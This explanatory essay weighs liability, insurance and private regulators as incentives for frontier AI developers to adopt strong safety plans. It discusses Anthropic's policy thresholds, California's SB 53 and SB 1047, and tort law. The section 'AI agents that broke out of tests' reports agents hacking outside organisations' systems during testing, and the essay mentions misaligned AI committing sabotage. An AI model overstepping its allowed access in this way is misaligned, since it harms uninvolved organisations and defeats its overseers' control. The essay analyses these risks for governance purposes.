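# Liability, insurance and private regulators as incentives to prevent AI catastrophes

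## What are AI safety plans, and why might they fail to prevent a catastrophe?

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models could contribute to a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass deaths or many billions of dollars. For example, someone might use a model to make a biological weapon, or an AI system with wide access to computer networks might act against the wishes of the people running it. To manage such risks, many frontier developers publish a safety plan, which companies and laws also call a "safety framework". It states which catastrophic risks the company tests for and what it will do about them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar documents, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI,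 a research group that studies AI policy.

AI developers write their own safety plans, and little forces them to write good ones or to follow them. Liability, insurance and private regulation could give developers a reason to do better. How much these incentives could help depends on what the plans contain and why they might fail.

### What a plan contains

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, is a detailed example of an AI safety plan. It is organised around four capability thresholds, each describing what an AI system must be able to do before Anthropic thinks stronger protection is necessary.

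| Threshold | What the AI system could do | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make and use such weapons | Keep automatic filters on the model, vet users who need exemptions, reward outsiders who find weaknesses, guard the model against theft |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Replace the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Extend the same protections to more uses, and give policymakers recommendations on early detection |
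| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on what its systems can do, how they tend to behave and how it monitors them |
| Automated research | Do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers | Log and analyse all critical development work, pursue ambitious security research, publish the findings |

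Anthropic uses evaluations, tests of what a model can do and how it tends to behave, to find out whether the model has crossed a threshold. Its 2023 policy relied on tests chosen in advance. Since October 2024, its staff have instead had to argue, from whatever evidence they have, that a model remains far enough below the threshold. In the current version, the company acknowledges that nobody can yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

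This leaves a lot to judgement, as the automated-research threshold shows. Anthropic treats the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also treats the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progressing twice as fast as before, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the change and further acceleration looks likely. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale (three times the computing power, used three times as efficiently), a year at double the rate would bring two years' progress, or a gain of about 81 times (9 × 9).

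On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met this threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that quotes the filing. The company based the finding on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and did not claim to have observed the doubling in current models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had already read an unredacted copy of Anthropic's August risk report and calculated from its figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Even people with unusually good access to the evidence disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR thought it plausible that the company had done so by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

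Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company may then develop or release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it only when the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that rivals' models pose similar dangers anyway. Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company if a risk report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. A staff member who wanted to slow a release could use these checks, but Anthropic created all of them, and its board can change them after consulting the Trust.

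### What the law requires

Anthropic calls its policy voluntary, which is still accurate even though California now requires large developers to have a plan. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first US state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a plan. According to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, it must also review the plan every year, publish any material change with a short reason within 30 days, and make no false statements about its compliance, except reasonable ones made in good faith. Developers must also report certain critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers, and give the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

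A developer that fails to comply with its own plan faces a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to another analysis by the Legislature. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, about 81,000 times the maximum penalty for a single violation. Violations can add up, and a lawsuit by the state would bring bad publicity, so the deterrent is larger than a single fine. But the fine is still very small compared with the harm at issue. The $1 million limit applies even to incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, as Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*.

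SB 53 contains prescriptive rules, which are legal requirements to take, or not to take, specified measures, enforced by the state whether or not any harm occurs. The measures are mostly writing, publishing and reporting. Developers still largely choose where to set thresholds and which safeguards are good enough, so a company that faithfully follows a weak plan can comply. A company can also weaken its plan if it publishes the change and gives a reason. GovAI reports that company frameworks also served as a foundation for New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Anthropic addresses SB 53's requirements in separate documents, so the policy described above can remain voluntary.

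Plans may have some indirect legal force through tort liability, the obligation to compensate people for wrongful injury even without a contract with them. The most common ground is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care that results in harm. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary AI standards already matter here, because US courts consider what would have been reasonable as well as what the industry usually does. They cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat's owner lost because the boat had no working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. By that reasoning, a developer could not excuse a weak plan by showing that its rivals' plans were also weak. However, a court would consider this only after someone had suffered harm and sued.

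### Why a company may do too little

Economists call an uncompensated cost to people outside a transaction an externality. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would be an externality. The developer would lose customers and perhaps go out of business, but most of the dead and injured would be people who had never dealt with it, and it would not pay for their losses unless a court ordered it to. A safeguard can therefore be well worth its price to society and still look like a bad purchase to the company. Economists study this gap with models of how much care a firm will choose to take.

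This can happen even if nobody at the company is reckless. Executives and engineers would live through the catastrophe too, and many say they took their jobs to prevent one. But competition makes it harder to act on good intentions. Anthropic reasons in its policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described a six-week delay as substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A safeguard that delays development by a month could therefore eliminate a large part of a company's lead.

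Competition would do less damage if customers, investors and officials could recognise and reward good safety plans, but they mostly cannot. Kierans and colleagues describe developers' testing and governance as highly opaque, and companies mostly verify safety themselves or through evaluators under contract to them. Schwarcz and Wolff add that many AI incidents never become public, and that the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used AI. Giving evaluators access to private information does not fully solve the problem. METR saw Anthropic's private evidence on the pace of its research, but because of redactions it could not pass on the company's forecasts for future models, so readers of its assessment could not check them.

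The company itself may not know enough. Zinner reports that, in a filing of 2 November 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reported that the company's prospectus also warned investors that some capabilities might be discovered only once a model was in use. How much a company knows depends partly on how hard it looks, and looking also takes money and time.

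### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's plan, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. According to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, the company would no longer halt work on a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one. Anthropic gave the collective-action reasoning set out above. It also blamed a political climate that had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, with little federal progress on safety.

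The current version still contains two commitments to delay. First, if Anthropic has or is about to have a model past the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay as needed to match them. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances, but it has no obligation to do so. The commitments therefore apply when delay would harm the company least, and not in a close race against careless rivals, when the public would probably need them most.

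Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the change, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the company with admitting the change openly but says it broke promises people had relied on, which will make future coordination between developers and governments harder. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow. All three views are compatible with the conclusion that a voluntary plan binds a developer only for as long as the developer chooses. Even Anthropic, which had built its reputation on caution, could withdraw its central promise by publishing a new version when keeping it looked likely to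 become expensive.

### AI agents that broke out of tests

More evidence came in the summer of 2026, when four developers disclosed that their AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) had broken into outside organisations' systems during testing. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives a chronology. In mid-July Hugging Face, an AI company, detected an intrusion into its data-processing systems, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible. On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude had hacked three organisations, which it declined to identify. Its staff had found the cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Meta's Muse model hacked another company after a misconfigured test, run by the security firm Irregular, gave it internet access. On 18 September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, Google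 disclosed that its Gemini model had got into three companies in May.

That makes as many as eight organisations, none of which had any say in how the developers set up their tests. The chronology lists no deaths or large financial losses. It is debatable whether these were near misses, meaning events that did limited harm but could easily have become catastrophes. Human hackers break into companies all the time, and an agent that guesses a password is far from causing mass deaths. The incidents are more relevant to the quality of safety plans. The rest of a plan depends on testing, because developers use tests to learn which safeguards a model needs, and here four developers failed to contain the tests themselves. In Google's case, about four months passed between the break-ins and public disclosure.

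The companies did make changes in the following months. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. In late November Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and reported that it had fixed over 18,000 internal security issues. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and in the same announcement he asked for binding legislation.

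Anthropic's decision to delay training without any legal order counts against the simplest version of the argument that companies will do too little. Investors did not seem to mind, since the company's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI. But one day of trading so soon after a stock-market debut is weak evidence, and Anthropic can end the delay whenever it chooses.

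### Three levers

Liability, insurance and private regulation would each affect a safety plan at a different point. Liability gives a developer a reason to prevent harm because it may have to pay for that harm afterwards. Under negligence, a court would ask whether the plan and the company's conduct showed reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the harm it caused however careful it had been, so it would have a reason to look for safeguards that a court would not think to require. Insurance would cover part of these payments in return for a premium. The insurer would then have a reason to examine the plan in advance and charge more for a weak one or refuse to cover it, although Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could judge most AI risks well enough to do this. A private regulator is a non-government body that sets or checks safety requirements under a government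 licence. It could compare the plan with goals set by government, check whether the company was following it, and withhold approval if not. California took a step in this direction in September 2026 with two laws on independent AI audits, which CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes. Under all three arrangements, the developer would still choose its own safeguards, but it would have more to lose if it chose badly.

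## Why might incentives work better than prescriptive rules?

Supporters of incentives would rather make AI developers pay for the harm they cause, and let them work out how to prevent it, than have the government require every developer to adopt the same safeguards. They think the government would often choose the wrong ones. Economists developed this argument for drivers, polluters and drug makers, and it only partly applies to AI.

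### The standard model of care

Steven Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, sets out the model in *Liability for Accidents* (2005). A company spends an amount x on care. The more it spends, the lower the probability of an accident, p(x), although each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. If an accident would do harm L, the expected harm is p(x)L, and the total cost to society is:

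x + p(x)L

This total is lowest at the level of care where one more dollar spent on care would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm. Shavell calls that level x*. A company that spends less skips worthwhile precautions, and one that spends more buys precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent.

Under strict liability with full damages, the company pays x for care and expects to pay p(x)L to victims. Its costs are the same as society's, so it chooses x* out of self-interest. The government does not need to know x*, because a court only has to measure the harm after an accident.

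Negligence can produce the same level of care, but courts need more information to apply it. Suppose a court treats spending x* on precautions as reasonable care. A company that spends x* owes nothing for accidents. If it spends less, it saves on care but becomes liable, which costs it more overall, so it spends x*. However, the court has to work out both what x* was and what the company actually did, and the company has no incentive to take precautions that a court could not observe. A careful company also pays nothing for accidents that happen despite its care, so it may do too much of the risky activity. For instance, an AI developer might release more models than it would if it had to pay for all the harm.

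Incentives could do better than a rule, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one kind of AI incident would cost $10 billion and has a 10% chance of happening each year, so the expected harm is $1 billion a year. The developer's engineers know of a measure that costs $300 million a year and halves the probability. It prevents $500 million of expected harm, so a fully liable developer adopts it. An agency that knows less about the technology instead requires a measure that costs $400 million and cuts the probability only to 7%, which prevents $300 million of expected harm.

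| Measure adopted | Yearly cost of measure | Probability of incident | Expected harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| The developer's choice | $300 million | 5% | $500 million | $800 million |
| The agency's rule | $400 million | 7% | $700 million | $1,100 million |

The rule makes society $100 million a year worse off than doing nothing. A liable developer might add its own measure. If that still halved the remaining risk, it would prevent $350 million of expected harm for $300 million. The total cost would then be $1,050 million, compared with $800 million if the developer took its measure without the rule.

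The example assumes that only the developer knows about the better measure. An agency that also knew about it could require it and achieve the same result. The example also assumes that the developer expects to pay for all the harm. A developer that expected to pay for less than 60% of it would save less than the $300 million the measure costs, and would turn it down.

The simple model also leaves out firms that build products on a frontier developer's models. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) includes them and finds that making the model's provider liable directly increases safety investment, but also makes everyone less profitable, which limits how much they can invest. Which effect is larger depends on the costs of accidents. The provider might also pass the cost of its liability on to the other firms by charging them more for access.

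### Shavell's four determinants

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Shavell asked when liability controls risk better than safety regulation. He argued that the answer depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might avoid being sued, and how much each system costs to run.

Frontier AI developers mostly know more about the risks they create than regulators do, which favours incentives over prescriptive rules. They can study unreleased models, internal test results and records of misuse that an agency would usually have to request. As Shavell explains in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), a regulator that cannot tell how dangerous each company is has to set one standard for all of them, suited to the average. The safest companies then spend too much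 on care and the most dangerous spend too little. Companies that are liable for harm instead adjust their care to the risks they know they create.

But there are only a few frontier developers, so a regulator could examine each one instead of writing rules for the average firm. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who opposes a central AI regulator, acknowledges in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the small number of firms makes the frontier relatively easy to observe. Developers also have large gaps in their knowledge. Anthropic, for example, admitted that it noticed an acceleration in its own research only afterwards. And governments may know more than developers about what terrorists or foreign states are trying to build. Developers' knowledge is therefore a stronger reason to use incentives for decisions about how to make a model safe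 than for decisions about which attackers to worry about.

Rules have an advantage over liability when the harm could exceed a company's assets, because a developer may be able to afford a safeguard that an agency requires even if it could never pay for the catastrophe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that harm can exceed even a large firm's assets.

The chance that those who cause harm will escape a lawsuit also favours rules, though it varies with the kind of harm. Shavell had in mind pollution and other harms that are hard to trace or that affect many people slightly. With AI, several companies may also have contributed to the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that product-liability law reaches the provider of a defective model "only with difficulty", and that contracts between the provider and its business customers do not help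 an injured outsider. Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold are more optimistic in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). They expect that victims will generally be able to trace AI harms to particular systems and the companies responsible.

Weil and Arnold are probably right about a disaster large enough for governments to investigate with every means they have. They are less convincing about harm that nobody recognises as caused by an AI system, since the developer may disclose its role late, as Google did with its model's break-ins, or not at all. Courts could in principle make up for injurers who escape liability by raising damages for those who don't. If victims successfully sue only half the time, doubling the damages restores the expected payment, but it also makes it even more likely that the company cannot pay.

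Shavell combines the problems of payment and escape in one formula. A company with assets y, which faces a probability q of a lawsuit after an accident, minimises:

x + p(x) × q × (the smaller of L and y)

In the worked example, suppose the developer has $6 billion in assets and an 80% chance of being sued. It then expects a $10 billion incident to cost it only $4.8 billion, or 48% of the harm. The $300 million measure would reduce its expected liability by only $240 million, so it would refuse to pay for it, even though neither its limited assets nor its chance of avoiding a lawsuit is extreme.

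Incentives cost less to administer than prescriptive rules, although probably not much less. Courts and lawyers work only after harm occurs, while a regulator must inspect companies every year. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, the regulator will inspect for an average of 100 years for each catastrophe that leads to a lawsuit. In *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012), Shavell treats this as a basic difference between liability and regulation. But inspecting a handful of developers would cost little compared with the possible harm, and litigation on behalf of thousands of victims would be very expensive.

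Two of the determinants favor liability and two favor regulation, but how much each one matters depends on the harm. Shavell concluded that liability should be the main control on ordinary accidents, while the law should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. An AI catastrophe is much more like the harms from those activities than like a car crash. The best argument for treating it differently from those harms, at least for a while, is that regulators know unusually little about how to prevent it.

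### The case against early rules

Prescriptive rules require officials to identify good precautions in advance. Weil and Arnold think this is especially hard in AI, where researchers are still developing best practices and disagree about how serious the risks are. Liability lets companies choose their own precautions, and a court can judge their conduct later with a fuller record of what happened. Liability also requires less political agreement. People who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe can accept a law under which developers pay only if one occurs, but they have good reason to oppose an expensive rule that applies immediately.

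Weil and Arnold compare liability to a carbon price, which makes companies pay for the damage from their emissions without telling them how to cut emissions. A tax on AI risk would be the closest equivalent to a carbon price, but nobody can measure the risk well enough to set the tax. Liability doesn't require that measurement, because courts assess damages after harm has occurred.

Even a rule that was sensible when written may soon be out of date. Many proposals apply only to models above some threshold, such as a set amount of computing power used in training. Ball argues that thresholds designed before reasoning models appeared would have missed them, although they were plainly at the frontier. Developers had made these models more capable through extensive reinforcement learning after the initial training, so the amount of initial training had become a worse guide to capability. A fixed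 threshold can also become too broad as computing gets cheaper and smaller firms start to train models that cross it.

Ball proposes regulating the company instead of the model, which would fix this particular mistake but would still be regulation. His broader objection is that regulatory agencies adopt new technology slowly and that Congress may fail to fund them even when both parties support their work. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls on AI chips and which he says has never had enough money to do so properly. He also worries that professions threatened by AI would lobby a central regulator to restrict useful products. His preferred alternative to a central regulator is private bodies working under government authority, not lawsuits.

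Prescriptive rules can also lead companies to pursue compliance instead of safety. Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and colleagues warn in *From Principles to Rules* (2024) that specific rules can encourage a box-ticking attitude. A safety team has limited staff and computing power, so if the law requires a test that is no longer informative, the team may have to postpone a better one to run it. Managers may also treat passing the test as proof that the model is safe. Under strict liability, passing an obsolete test would not reduce the damages the company owed if the model then caused harm.

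*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that compliance schemes cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only once people use an AI system. But it also cites a growing body of legal scholarship that finds both strict and fault-based liability inadequate for such systems.

### Anthropic's letters on SB 1047

These arguments affected SB 1047, a 2024 California bill introduced by state senator Scott Wiener. It targeted models costing more than $100 million to train. A California Assembly analysis described these models as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The bill would have required developers to write and follow safety plans, including enough testing to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. It would also have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and let the state sue a developer for large penalties before any harm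 occurred.

In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill unless legislators changed it. The company said that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, but it wanted the law to deter companies from causing harm instead of enforcing rules before any harm occurred. It cited its own experience as evidence that nobody yet knew what to require. Its leaders had spent months on its safety plan, and applying the plan to a single product launch had still uncovered many ambiguities. Anthropic warned that an agency with no experience of building frontier models might be wrong about what worked and might lock the industry into poor practices.

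Under Anthropic's alternative, developers would have to publish a safety plan, but the state would not decide what went into it. Before any harm, the state would mainly make sure that developers did this, followed their plans and were honest about them. If a plan that fell short of best practices then materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic accepted that courts should not blame a laptop maker for a terrorist's use of a laptop. It thought AI developers were different because they can train a model to refuse to help.

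The proposal was a form of negligence liability, so it still had the problem that Anthropic had identified. If best practices were too uncertain for an agency to write down, a court would also struggle to decide whether a plan had fallen short of them. The court would at least have the facts of an actual catastrophe, but by then it could only compensate the survivors. Anthropic also had a financial interest in the outcome, because it would have had to pay to comply with rules every year, but would have had to pay damages only if something went badly wrong.

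Legislators removed the Frontier Model Division from California's SB 1047 and greatly narrowed the state's power to enforce the bill before harm occurred. On 21 August 2024, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", although it was not certain. It was still concerned about the state's power over private auditors and the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm. Anthropic named stronger liability, private regulators and insurance regulation as ways to give developers a reason to write effective safety plans. It added that prescriptive rules could make more sense once best practices were better established, "perhaps in as little as 2-3 years", a range that began in August 2026.

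Newsom vetoed SB 1047. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the following year, it approved of the new bill's disclosure requirements and criticised the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. SB 53 adopted the first part of Anthropic's 2024 proposal, which was to require developers to publish plans and be honest about them, but its fines are a weak substitute for making developers liable for a catastrophe.

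### Developers who do not expect to pay

Liability can affect a developer's choices only through the payments it expects to make, and a developer may expect to pay too little because it underestimates the risk. In the example of the $10 billion incident, a developer that put the yearly probability at 2% when it is really 10% would think that halving the risk saves $100 million. It would then reject the $300 million measure, even though it is fully liable and able to pay. Shavell extends his model to this case and finds that regulation can correct the mistake if the regulator understands the risk better than the developer does.

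Anthropic's July letter presented the same feature as an advantage, saying that developers could decline to guard against risks they did not believe in, "though they do so at their own peril". But outsiders would share that peril, including people who had been much more worried than the developer.

Prescriptive rules, like liability, depend on punishment. A developer could ignore a rule that cost $300 million to follow if the fine for breaking it were $1 million. But unlike a court in a liability case, an agency can discover a missing safeguard before anyone is hurt, and can punish the developer repeatedly or stop it from releasing the model. Executives may respond more to a penalty they expect this year than to a much larger one that will probably never come. Insurers and private regulators could share this advantage, since they would also act before any harm.

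In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (2013), Joshua Schwartzstein and Andrei Shleifer offer a different reason to set standards early. Courts make mistakes, so even a careful company cannot be sure that it will avoid liability, and it may abandon a valuable product. A safety standard set in advance could reduce that uncertainty, particularly if compliance lowered the company's penalties or protected it from lawsuits altogether. On this view, early standards could encourage innovation if they were reasonably good, but critics of early AI rules doubt that they would be.

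### Rules about outcomes

A rule can set a risk limit without naming a safeguard. In the worked example, an agency could require the developer to reduce the yearly probability of an incident to 5%. The developer would choose the $300 million measure, as it would under full liability, and the agency would not need to know the measure existed.

Schuett and colleagues describe a range of requirements, from broad principles such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" to rules that specify a testing procedure. They recommend starting mostly with binding principles, having regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply, and urgently building the government's expertise. More specific rules would probably follow over time. Schuett and colleagues agree with Anthropic that safety practices are immature and that developers are best placed to improve them. But they think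 a regulator can judge whether a company's practices are adequate even if the regulator could not have designed them, so they want oversight to begin before harm occurs.

This is a strong reply to the claim that the government must wait until more is known. It also shows that the dispute over SB 1047 was only partly about prescriptive rules. The bill's "reasonable assurance" standard described a result and largely let the developer choose the tests. Anthropic's deeper objection was to letting officials decide, before any catastrophe, whether a developer had achieved that result.

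That objection has some force, since rules that specify outcomes spare the regulator from choosing safeguards. But the regulator still has to know whether the safeguards work. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that broad principles cost more to enforce and give companies less certainty. For catastrophes, the outcome is also very hard to measure. An inspector can measure the smoke from a factory chimney, but no test can show whether a model has a 5% or a 7% chance of causing a disaster. The regulator would have to rely on a reasoned argument from the developer, and judge it with less information than the developer has.

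The government could also combine the two approaches. In Shavell's 1983 model, this is best whenever liability is weakened but still substantial. The regulator sets a lower standard than it would without liability, and the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous companies to do more than the standard requires. If companies have too little to lose in court, however, liability adds nothing to regulation. A developer that has just raised $81 billion could pay for a $10 billion incident, so for harm of that size, modest rules plus liability look better than either alone. For a catastrophe that killed millions of people, the threat of paying damages would add much less.

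## What liability would a developer face for a catastrophe, and how could it be strengthened?

Suppose a man with basic laboratory training gets around the safeguards on a company's AI model. He uses the model to help him make a pathogen and releases it in an American city, where it kills 2,000 people. He has no money, so the victims' families sue the developer. Their claim would depend mainly on state tort law, and negligence is their clearest ground for suing. They would have to show that the developer owed the victims a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the deaths, and that the law allows compensation for the families' losses. The developer would argue that the killer alone was responsible.

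### The families' claim

A company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk of physical harm, as an article in Lawfare explains, so a developer would owe this duty even to people it had never dealt with. But judges sometimes make exceptions on policy grounds, which end a case before a jury hears it. For example, car dealers have no duty to check that their customers can legally drive. In 2023 California's Supreme Court decided that employers had no duty to stop workers from infecting their families with Covid-19, partly because of what such a duty would cost the community. An AI developer could similarly argue that it cannot be responsible for everything people do with a general-purpose tool. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls a complete exemption for misuse indefensible. A court would probably reject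 such an exemption if the developer's own safety plan named biological weapons as a risk.

The families would then have to identify something that a reasonable developer would have done differently. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who advocates stricter liability, thinks many claims would fail here. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he says a developer that had done all the standard training, testing and evaluation would probably escape liability for misuse, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. When a driver hits someone, courts ask whether he was speeding or drunk, not whether his trip was worth the risk to other people. Weil thinks they would likewise examine how carefully a developer had released its model, but not whether it should have released it at all.

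Ramakrishnan disagrees. In 2014 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use, and he thinks a court could say the same of an AI model. He also found no case in which a developer argued in its defense that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behavior. Developers say instead that they took reasonable precautions. Ramakrishnan is probably right that a court could find the release itself negligent. But a model that millions of people use safely is not much like a drug that nobody should take, and a jury would have to weigh the model's benefits against a risk that experts cannot measure.

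Causation would be even harder to prove. The families would have to show that the killer would have failed without the model, although he might have found the same help in textbooks or from a rival's model. They would also have to show that what the developer did wrong caused the deaths. Suppose it had carelessly left out a filter that would have stopped 30% of such attempts. Under the usual "more likely than not" standard of proof, the families would lose, because the filter would probably not have stopped this one.

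Courts sometimes relax this standard when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman had developed a fatal illness after a naval hospital prescribed her too high a dose of a drug. The appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. The same reasoning could help families who sued over a missing biological-weapons filter after a biological attack, but judges don't have to extend it to AI.

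The killer's crime would not automatically protect the developer from liability. Under a widely cited statement of US tort law, a company can still be liable after someone else's criminal act if it was careless because of the risk of such an act. The closest precedent is probably *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which the widow of a man killed in the 2001 anthrax attacks claimed that the anthrax had come from a government laboratory. Florida's Supreme Court ruled that a laboratory holding such material has a duty to guard against its theft and misuse. That would be a strong precedent if the killer had stolen the model. If he had opened an account instead, the developer could cite gun cases, in which courts have generally been unwilling to hold sellers liable for their customers' crimes.

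Even if the families won, the developer would not have to pay for all the harm. Negligence law covers death, injury and damage to property, but purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances. If the deaths and injuries led to $20 billion in damages, and closures cost local businesses another $50 billion, the developer might be liable for less than a third of the total. Its incentive to prevent the attack would be correspondingly weaker, even if it could afford to pay all $70 billion.

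### Harm by the developer's own agent

Some of these problems would disappear if there were no human criminal. The agents that broke out of tests in the summer of 2026 were under their developers' control. If one of them had shut down a hospital's computers and patients had died, the developer could not have blamed a customer, and it would have had logs of what the agent did. California law also bars defendants from arguing that they are not liable because an AI system acted autonomously.

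The families would still have to prove that the developer was negligent. Ramakrishnan proposes a rule to make this easier when a model clearly malfunctions, for example by doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The malfunction would be enough evidence of negligence for the case to reach a jury. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care. The rule builds on an existing doctrine that lets juries infer negligence from certain accidents, so judges could adopt it without new legislation.

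Financial crimes by an AI agent are harder to fit into current law. An employer is often liable for fraud that an employee commits at work, but an AI agent is not a legal person and cannot commit a tort. If an agent defrauded investors of billions of dollars, the investors might have no claim against even a negligent developer, because their losses would be purely financial. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a duty to take care that agents do not do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if humans did them.

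### Safety plans as evidence

A published safety plan could help either side. Developers can argue that following good industry practice shows reasonable care, as Weil and Arnold acknowledge. They could also point to compliance with the voluntary standards that Kierans and colleagues discuss, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST. The families could argue that the developer fell short of such a standard or broke its own plan. US courts generally accept a company's internal rules as evidence of what was reasonable, but not as the legal standard, so whether a developer followed its plan would not settle whether it was negligent.

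The plan would also make it hard for the developer to claim it had not foreseen the danger. Anthropic's plan, for instance, has a threshold for almost exactly what happens in the scenario.

SB 53 makes this evidence easier to obtain, because large developers must now publish plans. The law's findings state that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The families might argue that the developer's violation of SB 53 was itself evidence of negligence, even though only the Attorney General can sue for the statutory penalty.

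However, this gives developers a reason to write vague plans. A firm promise to run a test before every release creates evidence against the company if it skips the test, whereas a promise to test "as appropriate" creates very little. Ramakrishnan raises a similar concern about research into risks. A developer that investigates a danger thoroughly can point to its diligence, but it also creates records showing that it knew about the danger. If it releases the model anyway, those records might lead a jury to award punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct and are added to victims' compensation. Strict liability would not solve this, because evidence that the model could cause harm would still help the victims, and evidence of recklessness could still increase their damages.

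### Suits against chatbot companies

Courts have mostly considered these questions in cases about chatbots and suicide. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother in Florida sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had used the company's chatbots. In 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. She accepted that the chatbot was a product under product-liability law, which can make a company liable for harm from a defective product. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle the case along with four similar ones, so no jury decided whether they were liable.

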